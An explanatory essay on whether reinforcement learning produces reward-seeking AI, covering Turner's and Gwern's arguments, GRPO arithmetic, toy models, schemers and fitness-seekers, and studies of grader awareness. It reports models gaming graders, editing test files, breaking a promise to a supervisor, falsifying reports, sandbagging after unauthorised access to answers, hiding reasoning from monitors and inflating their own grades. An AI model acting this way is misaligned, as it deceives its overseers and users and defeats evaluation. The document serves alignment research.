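Training can strengthen the ability to learn in context. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on games such as Wordle and Minesweeper. The model played each game three times with the full record in its context, and its reward was the number of successes, so it was worthwhile to use the first try to gather information. The 14-billion-parameter version then matched GPT-5.2 on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind, neither of which it had trained on. *Meta-RL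 Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports that a related method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% to 19% on Sokoban, Minesweeper and a shopping task.

These models clearly learned to learn from experience, but that experience includes more than reward. In Mastermind, the response to each guess shows how close it was to the hidden code, and in a maze, moving around shows where the walls are. A model could do well in both by using this feedback and ignoring the record of its successes.

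### Following a number and wanting it

Suppose the trash robot has a recurrent network, and its builders train it in many rooms. The counter gives points for paper in some rooms and for cans in others, and a display on the wall shows the score. The robot learns to try one of each and then keep doing whatever raised the score. The builders then freeze its weights and put it in a room with a button. If the robot bumps into the button, the display jumps by 10, and the robot may well press the button again right away. One accidental press hardly affected the memoryless policy-gradient robot, but it may be enough to change this robot's behavior, even though the same outer algorithm trained both.

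That is a serious point in Gwern's favour, but it doesn't yet make the robot an intrinsic reward-seeker. One reason is that the robot follows the display, which need not show the number that trains it. During training, Wang and colleagues sent the same reward to the network and the training algorithm, so the reward the network saw always matched the reward that trained it. In the arithmetic task, Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 estimate the scores itself, and those scores weren't used for training. If someone disconnected the robot's display from the counter and made it show random numbers, the robot would presumably chase those numbers, since it can't see the counter.

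The robot's response to the display also depends on what the display predicted during training. If the display had always shown the reward with its sign reversed, the same algorithm would have produced a robot that tried to keep the number low. If pressing the button during training had raised the displayed number but not the reward, the robot would have learned to ignore the display after a press.

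A system can also use a number without wanting it to be high. A robot that only wants to collect what its owners want collected would still need the display to find out whether they want paper or cans. In rooms without a button, it would behave just like a robot that wants a high score.

In one of Wang and colleagues' bandit tasks, a network learned to use the reward from one arm purely as information. The bandit had eleven arms. One secret arm gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and an informative arm gave between 0.1 and 1. The size of the informative arm's reward indicated the position of the secret arm, so 0.2 meant the second arm. The network learned to pull the informative arm first, although a random choice among the others would have earned more on that pull, and then to go straight to the secret arm. A reward of 0.1 from the informative arm was as useful to it as a reward of 1. But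 the network used the information to earn more reward later, so the result doesn't show that it was indifferent to reward.

Bandit experiments can't show whether a network seeks reward for its own sake, because earning reward is the whole task. Turner's strict test requires a choice between reward and the task, which the tests with scores in context didn't offer either. One could run it by training a network across many tasks with a visible score, freezing its weights, and then letting it either finish a new task or raise the score without finishing.

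Gwern's objection also depends on the training setup. The network needs some form of memory, a way to observe the reward or something that predicts it, and tasks varied enough that no fixed habit does well. Gwern accepts that the outcome depends on such details, including how much data and computing power the training uses. If training continued through enough swaps, even a network without a separate memory might manage by using its changing weights as a record.

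Policy-gradient training can favour a network that tracks reward under the right conditions, although the algorithm doesn't build this in. Turner's claim about the default outcome could still be true, but the fact that a system was trained with PPO doesn't rule out that it seeks reward.

The network may not need to experience the reward first. Gwern points out that if an input named the better arm, the recurrent network would learn to use that input and could switch arms without failing first. For a language model, a description of the grader could play the same role.

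### When a planner becomes a habit

The change can also go the other way, from a planner to something simpler that makes the same choices. This is often worthwhile because planning takes a lot of computation. Gwern suggests that once the recurrent network has solved the swapping bandit, a short rule that counts recent rewards could replace it and use a tiny fraction of the computation.

That rule still depends on reward, but a simpler network trained to copy the behaviour need not depend on it. Suppose the arms stop swapping for a long time and the recurrent network always pulls left. Engineers then train a memoryless network to imitate its choices. The copy performs as well as the original until the arms swap again. The original then switches arms after about five failures, while the copy keeps pulling left. Gwern compares this to the *Baldwin effect* in evolution, in which a behaviour that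 every generation had to learn can become innate if it is always the same.

Something similar happens in real systems. MuZero's policy network, for example, needs almost no search to play Atari games well. The Sokoban network may also rely less on deliberation as it improves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that extra thinking time began to help within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve those without the extra time.

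A copy of a reward-seeking network can keep acting as the original did to get reward, even though its behavior no longer depends on reward. If the recurrent robot had settled into pressing the button, a memoryless copy would press it too. If the builders then unplugged the button, the original would detect that the display had stopped rising and could go back to collecting trash, but the copy would keep pressing.

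## Reinforcement learning on language models: what the model sees and what training favours

Companies train language models largely with policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, so Turner's argument covers them. But a language model has learned about rewards, tests and graders from text before this training begins, and it can write out a plan before it answers. It may also be able to predict how the grader will score its answer, even though it never receives the score.

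### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to PPO that uses fewer computing resources. PPO's critic is typically another network about as large as the language model. GRPO has no critic and instead compares several answers to the same question.

Suppose the task is to write a function that averages a list of numbers. The training program samples four answers and runs hidden tests on each. One of the tests uses an empty list.

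| Answer | What its reasoning considers | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guesses that the tests include an empty list, and handles it | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Follows the task description, and forgets the empty list | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Misreads the question | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Follows the task description, and thinks of the empty list | 1 | +1 |

The program subtracts the group's average score, here 0.5, and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5:

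A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The update then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in answers 1 and 4 more likely, and every token in answers 2 and 3 less likely. All the tokens in an answer get the same advantage, including those in the reasoning before the code. The rest of the objective is PPO's clipped ratio, minus a penalty for diverging from a frozen reference model.

The training program doesn't include the scores 1, 0, 0 and 1 in the model's input, which contains only the question and whatever the model has written so far. The model finishes all four answers before any of them is scored. The next time it is given the question, it receives the same input with updated weights. Engineers could put past scores into the prompt, as the experiments on in-context reinforcement learning did, but GRPO doesn't require it.

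If all four answers had received the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that failed this way from the first step because the task was so hard that every attempt scored zero. It concludes that reinforcement learning can only amplify what a model already does sometimes. A series of easier tasks can teach a model to do things it never did at first, but each stage has to start from something it occasionally does. Reasoning about reward must likewise appear in some answers before training can strengthen it.

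Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question. If only one of the 64 succeeds, its advantage is about +7.9, while each failure gets about −0.13. When there are only two possible scores, the size of the reward doesn't affect the advantage. If our robot made 64 attempts under GRPO and pressed the button in one of them, the press would get an advantage of about +7.9 whether its reward was 10 or 2. GRPO strongly reinforces the press once it happens, but doesn't make the robot more likely to find the button in the first place.

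### What a language model brings to training

The policy-gradient robot started with random weights, and nothing in its network represented reward. A language model has already been trained on reinforcement learning textbooks, advice on passing exams, and a lot of code written to satisfy tests. Some of its answers will mention tests or graders from the start of reinforcement learning, because people mention them in their writing.

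The model can also plan in writing. Everything it writes becomes part of its input, so the text works as a memory, much like the internal state of a recurrent network. In its reasoning, the model can propose a solution, predict that it would fail a test, and change it before submitting.

The model's input can also reveal how the grader works, as it did in the case of the grader.py file. A prompt may include the rubric, the list of points on which a grader will judge the answer, and a coding agent may run the visible tests and read that three passed and one failed. Those test results are close to the reward, though they aren't the reward itself. When the tests are hidden, the model can still guess what they check. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that such reasoning about graders and oversight, which it calls *metagaming*, became more common during the training of its o3 model.

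A model in this position could tailor its work to the grader without ever having received a reward as input, whereas the Q-learner and the recurrent bandit player both had to receive rewards before they changed their behaviour.

### How training reinforces thoughts about the grader

In the example, answer 1 included a guess about what the tests would contain. The update makes that guess more likely, along with the rest of the answer. It would do so even if the guess had played no part in the success.

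One group doesn't show much about whether training favours mentioning the tests, because answer 4 gets the same advantage without mentioning them. Training favours it if answers that mention the tests score better than the average answer. Suppose 5% of answers mention them and pass 70% of the time, while the rest pass 50% of the time. The average score is then 0.51. By the formula used for the robot's three actions, the expected push towards mentioning the tests is 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.51), or about 0.01. This push is small, but it grows as the mentions become more common.

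GRPO compares answers to the same question, so it won't reinforce thoughts about tests merely because they occur on easy questions. But if long, careful reasoning passes more often and also happens to mention the tests more often, training strengthens both habits. DeepSeekMath also describes a version of GRPO in which a second network scores each step of the reasoning, so different steps get different advantages. That network could give low scores to thoughts about the tests, but OpenAI warns that a model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to hide such thoughts and keep acting on them.

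When a model can score equally well by thinking about the user or about the grader, how often it does each at the start of training matters. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies whose shares training adjusts. They proved that if two policies tie for the highest reward and at least one other does worse, the ratio of the more common policy to the less common one keeps rising. Training pushes each policy by its share times its advantage, and the two advantages are equal, so the more common policy gets the bigger push.

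Suppose 20% of answers reason about the user and always succeed, 10% reason about the grader and always succeed, and 70% fail. If training follows the exact gradient, then by the time 99% of answers succeed, about 92% reason about the user and 7% about the grader. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1, although both kinds of answer always earned the same reward. If the starting shares had been swapped, reasoning about the grader would have become dominant in the same way.

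*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the AI safety research group Geodesic, studies training that estimates the gradient from a few samples. Runs that start evenly balanced between behaviours settle on different ones, depending on what the model happens to try first. In another case, honest work succeeds 80% of the time and a hack always works. If hacking is rare enough at the start, the model learns honest work first. With enough further training under the exact gradient, it moves to the hack, so a good starting point only delays hacking in this toy model. Geodesic expects similar behaviour from GRPO but stresses that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

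Barzdukas and colleagues also built a small language model that fits their theory. They trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, or "Bob", who does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A raised accuracy on those questions from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on B to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Nothing in the reward referred to Alice, but training made the model act as Alice more often, which included refusing B. Training could favour a policy that thinks about its grader in the same way, along with behaviour that nobody sees until the grader is gone. The experiment shows that this can happen when researchers deliberately train the two policies into a model, but how far an ordinary model resembles such a mixture is an open question.

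### What Turner withdrew and what he kept

In a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, Turner withdraws one of his arguments from 2022. He had reasoned that for reward to become a system's main goal, thoughts about reward would have to be reinforced early in training, before the system knows that reward exists. People, for comparison, come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. Turner now says he had a robot in mind and didn't appreciate how much a language model already knows when reinforcement learning begins. By his account of how reward works, training can strengthen thoughts about reward if the model already has them.

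He gives two other reasons why he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he used to. First, models are trained on many stories in which clever AIs chase reward, and a model that classifies itself as a clever AI may act the same way. Second, he thinks it has turned out to be easier than he expected to give language models goals. That would include the goal of getting reward, which a developer might be able to give a model just by asking it to pursue reward.

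Turner still holds that reinforcement learning does not by definition produce reward-maximisers, that reward functions in realistic settings don't express what the designers or the system want, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't, in practice, mainly pursue the reward signal. The first claim is about definitions, so no experiment on language models could overturn it, while the third is a prediction.

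Turner's prediction was about systems that pursue the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. Many readers thought the spread of reward hacking had disproved it. Turner replies that almost all observed cases are specification gaming, such as writing the expected test outputs into the code instead of the function the user asked for. He cites as support an Anthropic experiment in which models hardly ever overwrote the reward function, though they had the chance.

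He also cautions against reading too much into a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase about AIs from its training text, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing it as an end.

The distinction is sound, and hard-coded test outputs are weak evidence against him. A model usually hard-codes outputs when it can't write the real function, which would also have earned the reward. The strict test for giving up the task for the reward requires that doing the task honestly would earn nothing, so such a model doesn't meet it.

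But Turner's prediction is hard to falsify. It fails only if someone publishes a case in which standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that teach reward-seeking, yields a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied settings. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself. A model could reason at length about its grader, write whatever the grader seemed to reward against the user's wishes, and never try to alter the scoring code. That model would be a reward-seeker under the broad test of Højmark and colleagues, but it would not falsify Turner's prediction.

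Testing a second prediction requires evidence that training, rather than stories about AI, caused the behaviour. Researchers could look for this evidence by trying to reproduce the result in a model that was never exposed to text about AI. That would help explain where reward-seeking comes from, but a developer whose model has been exposed to those stories would have a reward-seeking model whatever the cause.

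### Are language models model-based in effect?

Turner's argument excludes model-based agents, and some critics put language models in that group even before any reinforcement learning. Language models trained with GRPO don't meet the textbook definition, because GRPO has no component that predicts the next state of the environment, but the critics are referring to what the network has learned to do. A language model that continues "if I delete the failing test, the suite will" with "pass" has predicted the result of an action. The network in Gwern's bandit example had to learn its model of the levers from reward, whereas a language model learns a broad model of the world from text.

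This seems right, and it weakens any argument that relies on policy-gradient learners being unable to look ahead. But it doesn't establish what the model is looking ahead for. Unlike MuZero, a language model has no formula that ranks imagined futures by predicted reward. Its weights determine which of the futures it describes will guide its actions, and they might favour a passing grade, a satisfied user, or code that looks like the code it has read. Looking ahead makes the model better at whichever of these it pursues.

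So the critics and Turner can both be right, because a language model may plan well enough to find the button without ever having pressed it, and still not seek the reward it gives for its own sake. Whether it comes to do so depends on which thoughts reinforcement learning strengthens over a whole training run, which may include thousands of tasks.

### Reward-seeking skill against local skill

*Physics of RL*, a post by one of the researchers behind earlier work on training models not to scheme, offers a toy model of that process. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about getting reward and those that don't. The expected reward in one training environment is

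R = p·s + (1 − p)·l

Here p is the share of attempts with reward-seeking reasoning, s (the *reward-seeking skill*) is the average reward of those attempts, and l (the *local skill*) is the average reward of the others. The local skill is called local because a trick for one environment may be useless in the next. The toy model doesn't distinguish between intrinsic and instrumental reward-seeking.

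Suppose 1% of attempts reason about reward and succeed 70% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time. Each of the three quantities depends on one adjustable number, its logit, and the gradient of R gives the push on each:

- habit of reasoning about reward: p(1 − p)(s − l) ≈ 0.002
- reward-seeking skill: p·s(1 − s) ≈ 0.002
- local skill: (1 − p)·l(1 − l) ≈ 0.25

Training strengthens local skill over a hundred times as much as either of the others, because 99% of attempts use it. By the time local skill has caught up at 70%, the share of reward-seeking attempts has risen only from 1% to 1.003%. Reasoning about reward then has no advantage left, so training no longer favours it.

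Adding environments changes this if the habit of reasoning about reward transfers between them and local skills don't. Each environment then strengthens the shared habit, but only one environment trains each local skill. If the habit transfers fully and reward-seeking skill is held at 70% to keep the arithmetic simple, the shares are as follows.

| Number of environments | Reward-seeking share when local skill catches up |
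|---|---|
| 1 | 1.003% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 3% |
| 300 | 40% |

The share passes one half at about 303 environments. If only 0.1% of attempts had reasoned about reward at the start, it would take about 3,000. Similarly, in the simulations in *Physics of RL*, the rarer the reasoning is at first, the more varied the training has to be before it becomes dominant, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

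After local skill catches up, the outcome depends on which skill improves faster. If lessons about graders also carry over fully between environments, then with 300 environments and half of all attempts reasoning about reward, reward-seeking skill improves about 300 times as fast as any one local skill. If those lessons don't carry over, local skill can still overtake reward-seeking skill.

Training in a single environment can also favour reward-seeking, if reward-seeking starts with a large enough advantage or if skill at it improves much faster than local skill. For example, a model that asks itself what the grader checks may discover good strategies sooner. One commenter on the post suggests that a drive tailored to one kind of task might instead bring the best strategies to mind more readily.

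The post's conclusion about varied training depends on two main conditions. Reasoning about reward must raise the score on average, and it must carry over at least as well as local skills do. The first condition can easily fail, because thinking about the grader adds nothing if the task description specifies exactly what the grader checks and the grader makes no mistakes. It helps when tests are hidden, rubrics are vague or graders are faulty.

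The toy model also makes simplifying assumptions, several of which the post calls unrealistic. Every attempt either reasons about reward or doesn't, practice at one skill never helps the other, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. Local skill probably also helps reward-seeking attempts, because a model that works out what a grader rewards must still be able to write the code. If so, reward-seeking would prevail more easily than it does in the toy model.

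One commenter objects that the toy model leaves out the difficulty of learning. If reasoning about reward depends on local skill in every environment, a network with limited capacity might do better to use all of it for local skill. But if reasoning about reward generalises very well, training might favour it however rare it was at the start, because one easily learned skill would replace many that are harder to learn. Accounting for this difficulty could therefore make training either more or less likely to favour reasoning about reward.

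The same commenter points out that being useful everywhere doesn't define reward-seeking, since arithmetic is useful in many environments too. This weakens the conclusion, because training across varied tasks should favour any general way of working, including "find out what the user wants and do it". The toy model compares reward-seeking only with narrow tricks. Variety gives reward-seeking no special advantage over another general aim, and which of the two training favours depends on how often the grader's verdict differs from what the user wants.

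The post's author says in the comments that the aim is only to separate acting in ways that earn reward from thinking about the grading process and optimising for it. This fits the broad test better than the strict one. Another commenter objects that the contrast blurs two distinctions, whether a system plans ahead and whether it treats the grading process as something it can change. An AI rewarded for a user's step count could plan to rewrite the counter or to force the user to exercise. A system that doesn't plan ahead could also arrive at either behaviour by trial and error.

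Nobody has yet checked the toy model against a real training run. The post proposes starting with small language models in which researchers can set the initial share of reward-seeking reasoning and measure how well it transfers. It describes existing large runs as too messy for testing the assumptions one by one.

### Motives that training can't tell apart

*Physics of RL* quantifies a broader idea called the *behavioral selection model*. The idea is that patterns of thought associated with high reward become more influential as training proceeds. Redwood Research draws this as a causal graph in which a motive leads to actions, the actions lead to reward, and reward gives the motive more influence over the deployed model. A motive is *fit* to the extent that acting on it leads training to keep it.

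Three kinds of motive can be almost perfectly fit. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something close to it in the graph, such as being deployed. A *schemer* wants something it would bring about through its influence after training, and earns reward to get that influence. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives that together earn as much reward as either of the other two. In the robot's case, a fitness-seeker might want points, a schemer might plan to take over the building next year, and a kludge might be a separate habit for each room.

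All three can behave identically throughout training, so the reward doesn't favour any one of them. Redwood Research expects other features to matter, such as simplicity, which counts against a kludge because a kludge needs a separate motive for each type of task. The calculation with 300 environments compares a kludge with a single general motive. It also suggests that the variety of graders matters more than the number of tasks. If a company scored ten thousand tasks with the same three graders, a kludge of three habits might be enough.

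The graph doesn't show how to identify which motivation training has favoured. Comments on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* note that a schemer thinks about reward just as often as a model that values reward for itself, so frequent reasoning about graders doesn't distinguish between them.

Details of the algorithm can change which motive training favours. A single reward at the end of an answer gives every action in it the same return, but PPO clips its updates separately for each action, and GRPO does so for each token. Redwood Research suggests that this could make the incentives of different actions within an episode conflict slightly, and so favour a motive concerned only with the current action. It thinks this is less plausible when an action is a single token, which leaves little room for such calculation.

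Selection also continues after reinforcement learning ends, because developers test a model before they release it. A model that openly seeks reward would probably fail some of those tests. Redwood Research warns that if developers respond by training until the signs disappear, they may end up with a model that wants to be deployed and will give up reward to look trustworthy.

### Using a grader while the model answers

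So far the grader has worked only during training. Engineers can also run one while the model is in use. In *best-of-n selection*, the model writes n answers, a grader scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score:

chosen answer = argmax over y₁, …, y_n of R(y)

The model's weights don't change, and the model may not be seeking a high score. But in the terms of the opening section, the system as a whole seeks reward by design, because its designers programmed it to pick the highest-scoring candidate from those the model writes. If one candidate does the task and another only fools the grader into giving a higher score, the user gets the second.

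That limit matters less as n grows. Suppose 1% of the model's answers contain a trick that the grader rates above every honest answer. The user sees the trick 1% of the time if the model writes one answer, 15% of the time if the grader picks from 16, and 63% if it picks from 100. Selection can raise the chance of any particular answer by at most a factor of n, so with n = 100, a trick that the model writes once in a million answers would reach the user at most once in 10,000.

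*Guided search* avoids this limit by applying the grader to unfinished answers. At each step the model proposes several continuations, the grader scores them, and the search continues from the best one. The grader can be a network like the one DeepSeekMath trained to score individual reasoning steps. The method resembles MuZero's search, with the language model proposing moves and the grader scoring positions.

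Suppose a trick for gaming the grader takes ten steps, and at each step the model has a 10% chance of continuing towards it. The model would write the whole trick about once in ten billion answers, so best-of-n would almost never find it. But if the search tries 16 continuations at each step, 160 in total, and the grader scores the ones that lead to the trick higher, the search completes the trick about 13% of the time. A system can therefore game its grader often even if the model alone hardly ever does.

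Whether such a system also tampers with the grader depends on when the scoring happens. If the grader scores each proposal before anyone carries it out, a plan to rewrite the grader gets only the score that the present grader gives it. Current-function planning gives the same protection. The system can still favour text that misleads the grader, which is tampering with the grader's input. If the system instead runs each candidate program and then reads the score, a program that overwrites the tests can get the highest score. Engineers can prevent that by keeping the tests where the candidate programs can't reach them.

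Removing the grader ends this kind of reward-seeking, unless engineers have trained the model on the answers the grader selected. DeepSeekMath describes *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, which samples answers from a model, keeps those with correct final answers, and trains the model to imitate them. If a faulty grader filtered the answers, the model would learn to write ones that exploit the grader's faults, even with the grader gone, much as Dreamer's policy keeps what it learned from a reward predictor it no longer uses.

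## Reward-seeking measured in language models

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether reinforcement learning makes language models seek reward. The most direct experiment applies the broad test of Højmark and colleagues. Their main difficulty was changing what a model believes about its grader, as the test requires.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to measure by describing the grader in the prompt, the obvious approach, because capable models often recognise such a description as a test. One model followed the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward this, so it appeared loyal to users while trying to please a grader.

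Højmark and colleagues instead used *synthetic document finetuning*. They trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that treat some claim as true. The model absorbs the claim as background knowledge, so the test prompt doesn't have to mention it. The documents describe only what graders or people prefer and never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model could then copy that AI.

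In early trials, each set of documents covered a single authority, and the method failed. Models changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was then given documents in which EU law required list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The model inferred that the leadership must agree with EU law, and it wrote comprehensions.

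The final method, *contrastive* finetuning, sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is siding with the grader, and it can't be doing so because it thinks users want the same thing. With G for the grader, D for the other authority, f for a feature such as comprehensions and ¬f for its opposite, the gap is

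R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

where R is how often the feature appears in the model's code. A gap in percentage points is misleading when a model nearly always uses the feature anyway, so the main measure is the gap in log-odds:

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), with logit p = ln(p/(1 − p))

A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them, so the second counts as the larger change. Rates of 0% or 100% would give infinite values, so the calculation adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count.

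The features are three Python style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and error handling that recovers or stops immediately. The authorities are OpenAI's grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, which serves as a control because there is little reason to expect it to influence a coding model. Each side of a conflict gets about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens.

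### Checking the method on models with known targets

To check that their method did not point to the grader for every model, Højmark and colleagues made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They trained each to please a different authority: the grader, users or the leadership. For each version, they told the model to act for that authority and kept the attempts in which it did. Then they removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing the authority were its own goal, and trained it on the result.

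On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. When the grader and users swapped preferences, for example, the grader-pleasing version's rate of using comprehensions changed by 81 percentage points. On the other three sets of tasks, the method identified the right authority for all but the user-pleasing version, which slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, since gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before this training and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well.

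That is plausible, because the training did move the gaps towards users. But it means a single gap is weak evidence of whom a model serves, since some documents may be more convincing than others. Comparing two versions of the same model is safer, because both read the same documents.

Redwood Research provided a more independent check with two models it had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The tasks rewarded passing the unit tests, and both models had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on comprehensions. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 for the original, and 15 for the trained Kimi K2.5, up from 2. This fits Redwood Research's impression that the gpt-oss model had been quicker to learn to seek reward and reasoned about it more openly.

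The gpt-oss model changed its coding style to suit the grader much more than before. A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain this, since the documents never mentioned such tricks. The result is good evidence that rewarding one kind of cheating can make a model attend to its grader more generally. The evidence from Kimi is weaker because its gaps were small, and on one set of tasks they were uncertain or negative. There is also less reason to expect Kimi, which isn't an OpenAI model, to adapt to OpenAI's grader.

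### OpenAI's o3 during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of feature, pair of authorities and direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints when the documents set the grader against another authority. It changed comparatively little when they set two other authorities against each other, so the later checkpoints had not just become more obedient to authorities in general. Later checkpoints might also absorb documents better or reason for longer, but Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations and found none adequate. Of the four sets of tasks they had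 also used to check the method, two showed the rise clearly and two gave mixed results.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In the new documents, either the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, or the reverse. The test is a coding job that requires a particular file-editing tool. To get access, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. The table shows how often the model broke that promise and the log-odds gap calculated from the two rates.

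| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. A second task, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model kept its promise, so it made the promise and used the tool anyway.

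The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks didn't make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, but learning that the leadership demands honesty had hardly any effect when the grader rewarded the opposite. One would expect this pattern from a model that already assumed graders reward finished work.

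Counting mentions of graders would have missed most of this change. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%. A model's choices can evidently come to depend much more on graders while it mentions them at about the same rate.

These results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks, and the checkpoints lack the safety training that developers add before release. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively, so if another model showed no gap, it might not seek reward, or the documents might have failed to change its beliefs. The extra training could also have altered the models in other ways, but nobody compared them broadly with the originals on unrelated tasks.

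The test also does not separate intrinsic from instrumental reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos that shows the difficulty. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It may have been protecting some longer-term aim, or only trying not to lose its score for that task.

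### Grader awareness inside Claude

Anthropic has looked for reward-seeking in its models' internal activity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first describes cases in the model's written reasoning. Early in training, the model had to add a post to a business's social media tool. Nobody had told it that the task was graded, but it listed what "the grader probably checks" and ticked off each item. In another task, the user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user about the date, the model guessed that the grader's clock might be set earlier. Anthropic found no clear cases like this in the final model.

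Anthropic looked for reasoning that the model doesn't write down by using a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that turns a model's internal activity at one point in a text into a short description. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and generated descriptions for fifty random points in each. In about 5% of the episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned one. By a separate measure, which also counted episodes with graders in the prompt, the model showed signs of trying to game the grader in 0.5% of episodes.

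These figures are rough because the tool can produce made-up content and fifty points cover only a small part of a long episode. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, analyzes a somewhat different version of the model. It divides the coding tasks used in training by how likely they were to reward a model for exploiting its grader, which is itself a language model. In most cases the model seemed only to register that a grader existed. Signs of gaming the grader appeared almost entirely in the high-risk tasks, where awareness of the grader also grew over training. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the autoencoder.

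Anthropic checked these results with *probes*. It recorded the model's internal activity on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and on versions saying the code would be graded. The difference in activity between the original phrase and each version is a direction that represents being graded. High-risk tasks activated these directions more strongly than low-risk ones. Within the high-risk tasks, episodes where the autoencoder had found grader awareness also activated them more strongly than the other episodes.

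To test whether the awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the same directions while the model worked on high-risk tasks, a form of *steering*. The model then flagged minor decisions as judgement calls less often, drew less attention to its own good conduct, and announced less often that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour on these tasks also fell, and it fell most when Anthropic suppressed the direction that referred most specifically to exploiting a grader.

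The model's representation of the grader was therefore helping it earn reward, but it mostly affected how solutions were presented. Suppressing the representation left the content of the solutions largely the same and didn't cause any egregious increase in misaligned tendencies. The broad test changes what the model thinks the grader wants. This experiment instead suppressed the whole idea of a grader, so it can't show whether the model would have followed a different grader's preferences.

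Grader awareness was low when Anthropic's own staff used the model for coding. Anthropic also rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. This reduced the three habits and the reward, but it reduced grader awareness only modestly, so something other than this awareness must also contribute to the habits. The model may have learned to use this style on tasks that look a certain way.

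### Models that grade themselves

If a model's output includes its own grade, and that grade is the reward, the model can get full marks without doing the task. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B this way with REINFORCE. They first proved that if full marks are always available and honest work earns at most r on average, the best possible policy gives itself a 1, which earns at least 1 − r more than honest work at every step.

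The update rule makes it likely that training will find this policy, though the proof doesn't show that it will. Suppose a model gives itself 0.6 half the time and 0.8 half the time, so its average reward is 0.7. By the formula used for the robot's three actions, the expected push is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 towards the higher grade and the same amount away from the lower one. The model already gives slightly higher grades often, which wasn't true of the robot pressing its button, so training has plenty to reinforce.

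When Llama graded its own summaries and the grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the summaries' score, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, its summaries scored about 0.20. When the model graded itself but the grades didn't affect its reward, they were about 0.55 too high, compared with 0.92 when they set the reward. More than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and the incentive added the rest. On sentiment classification, where answers are clearly right or wrong, the grades were only about 0.20 too high even with the incentive.

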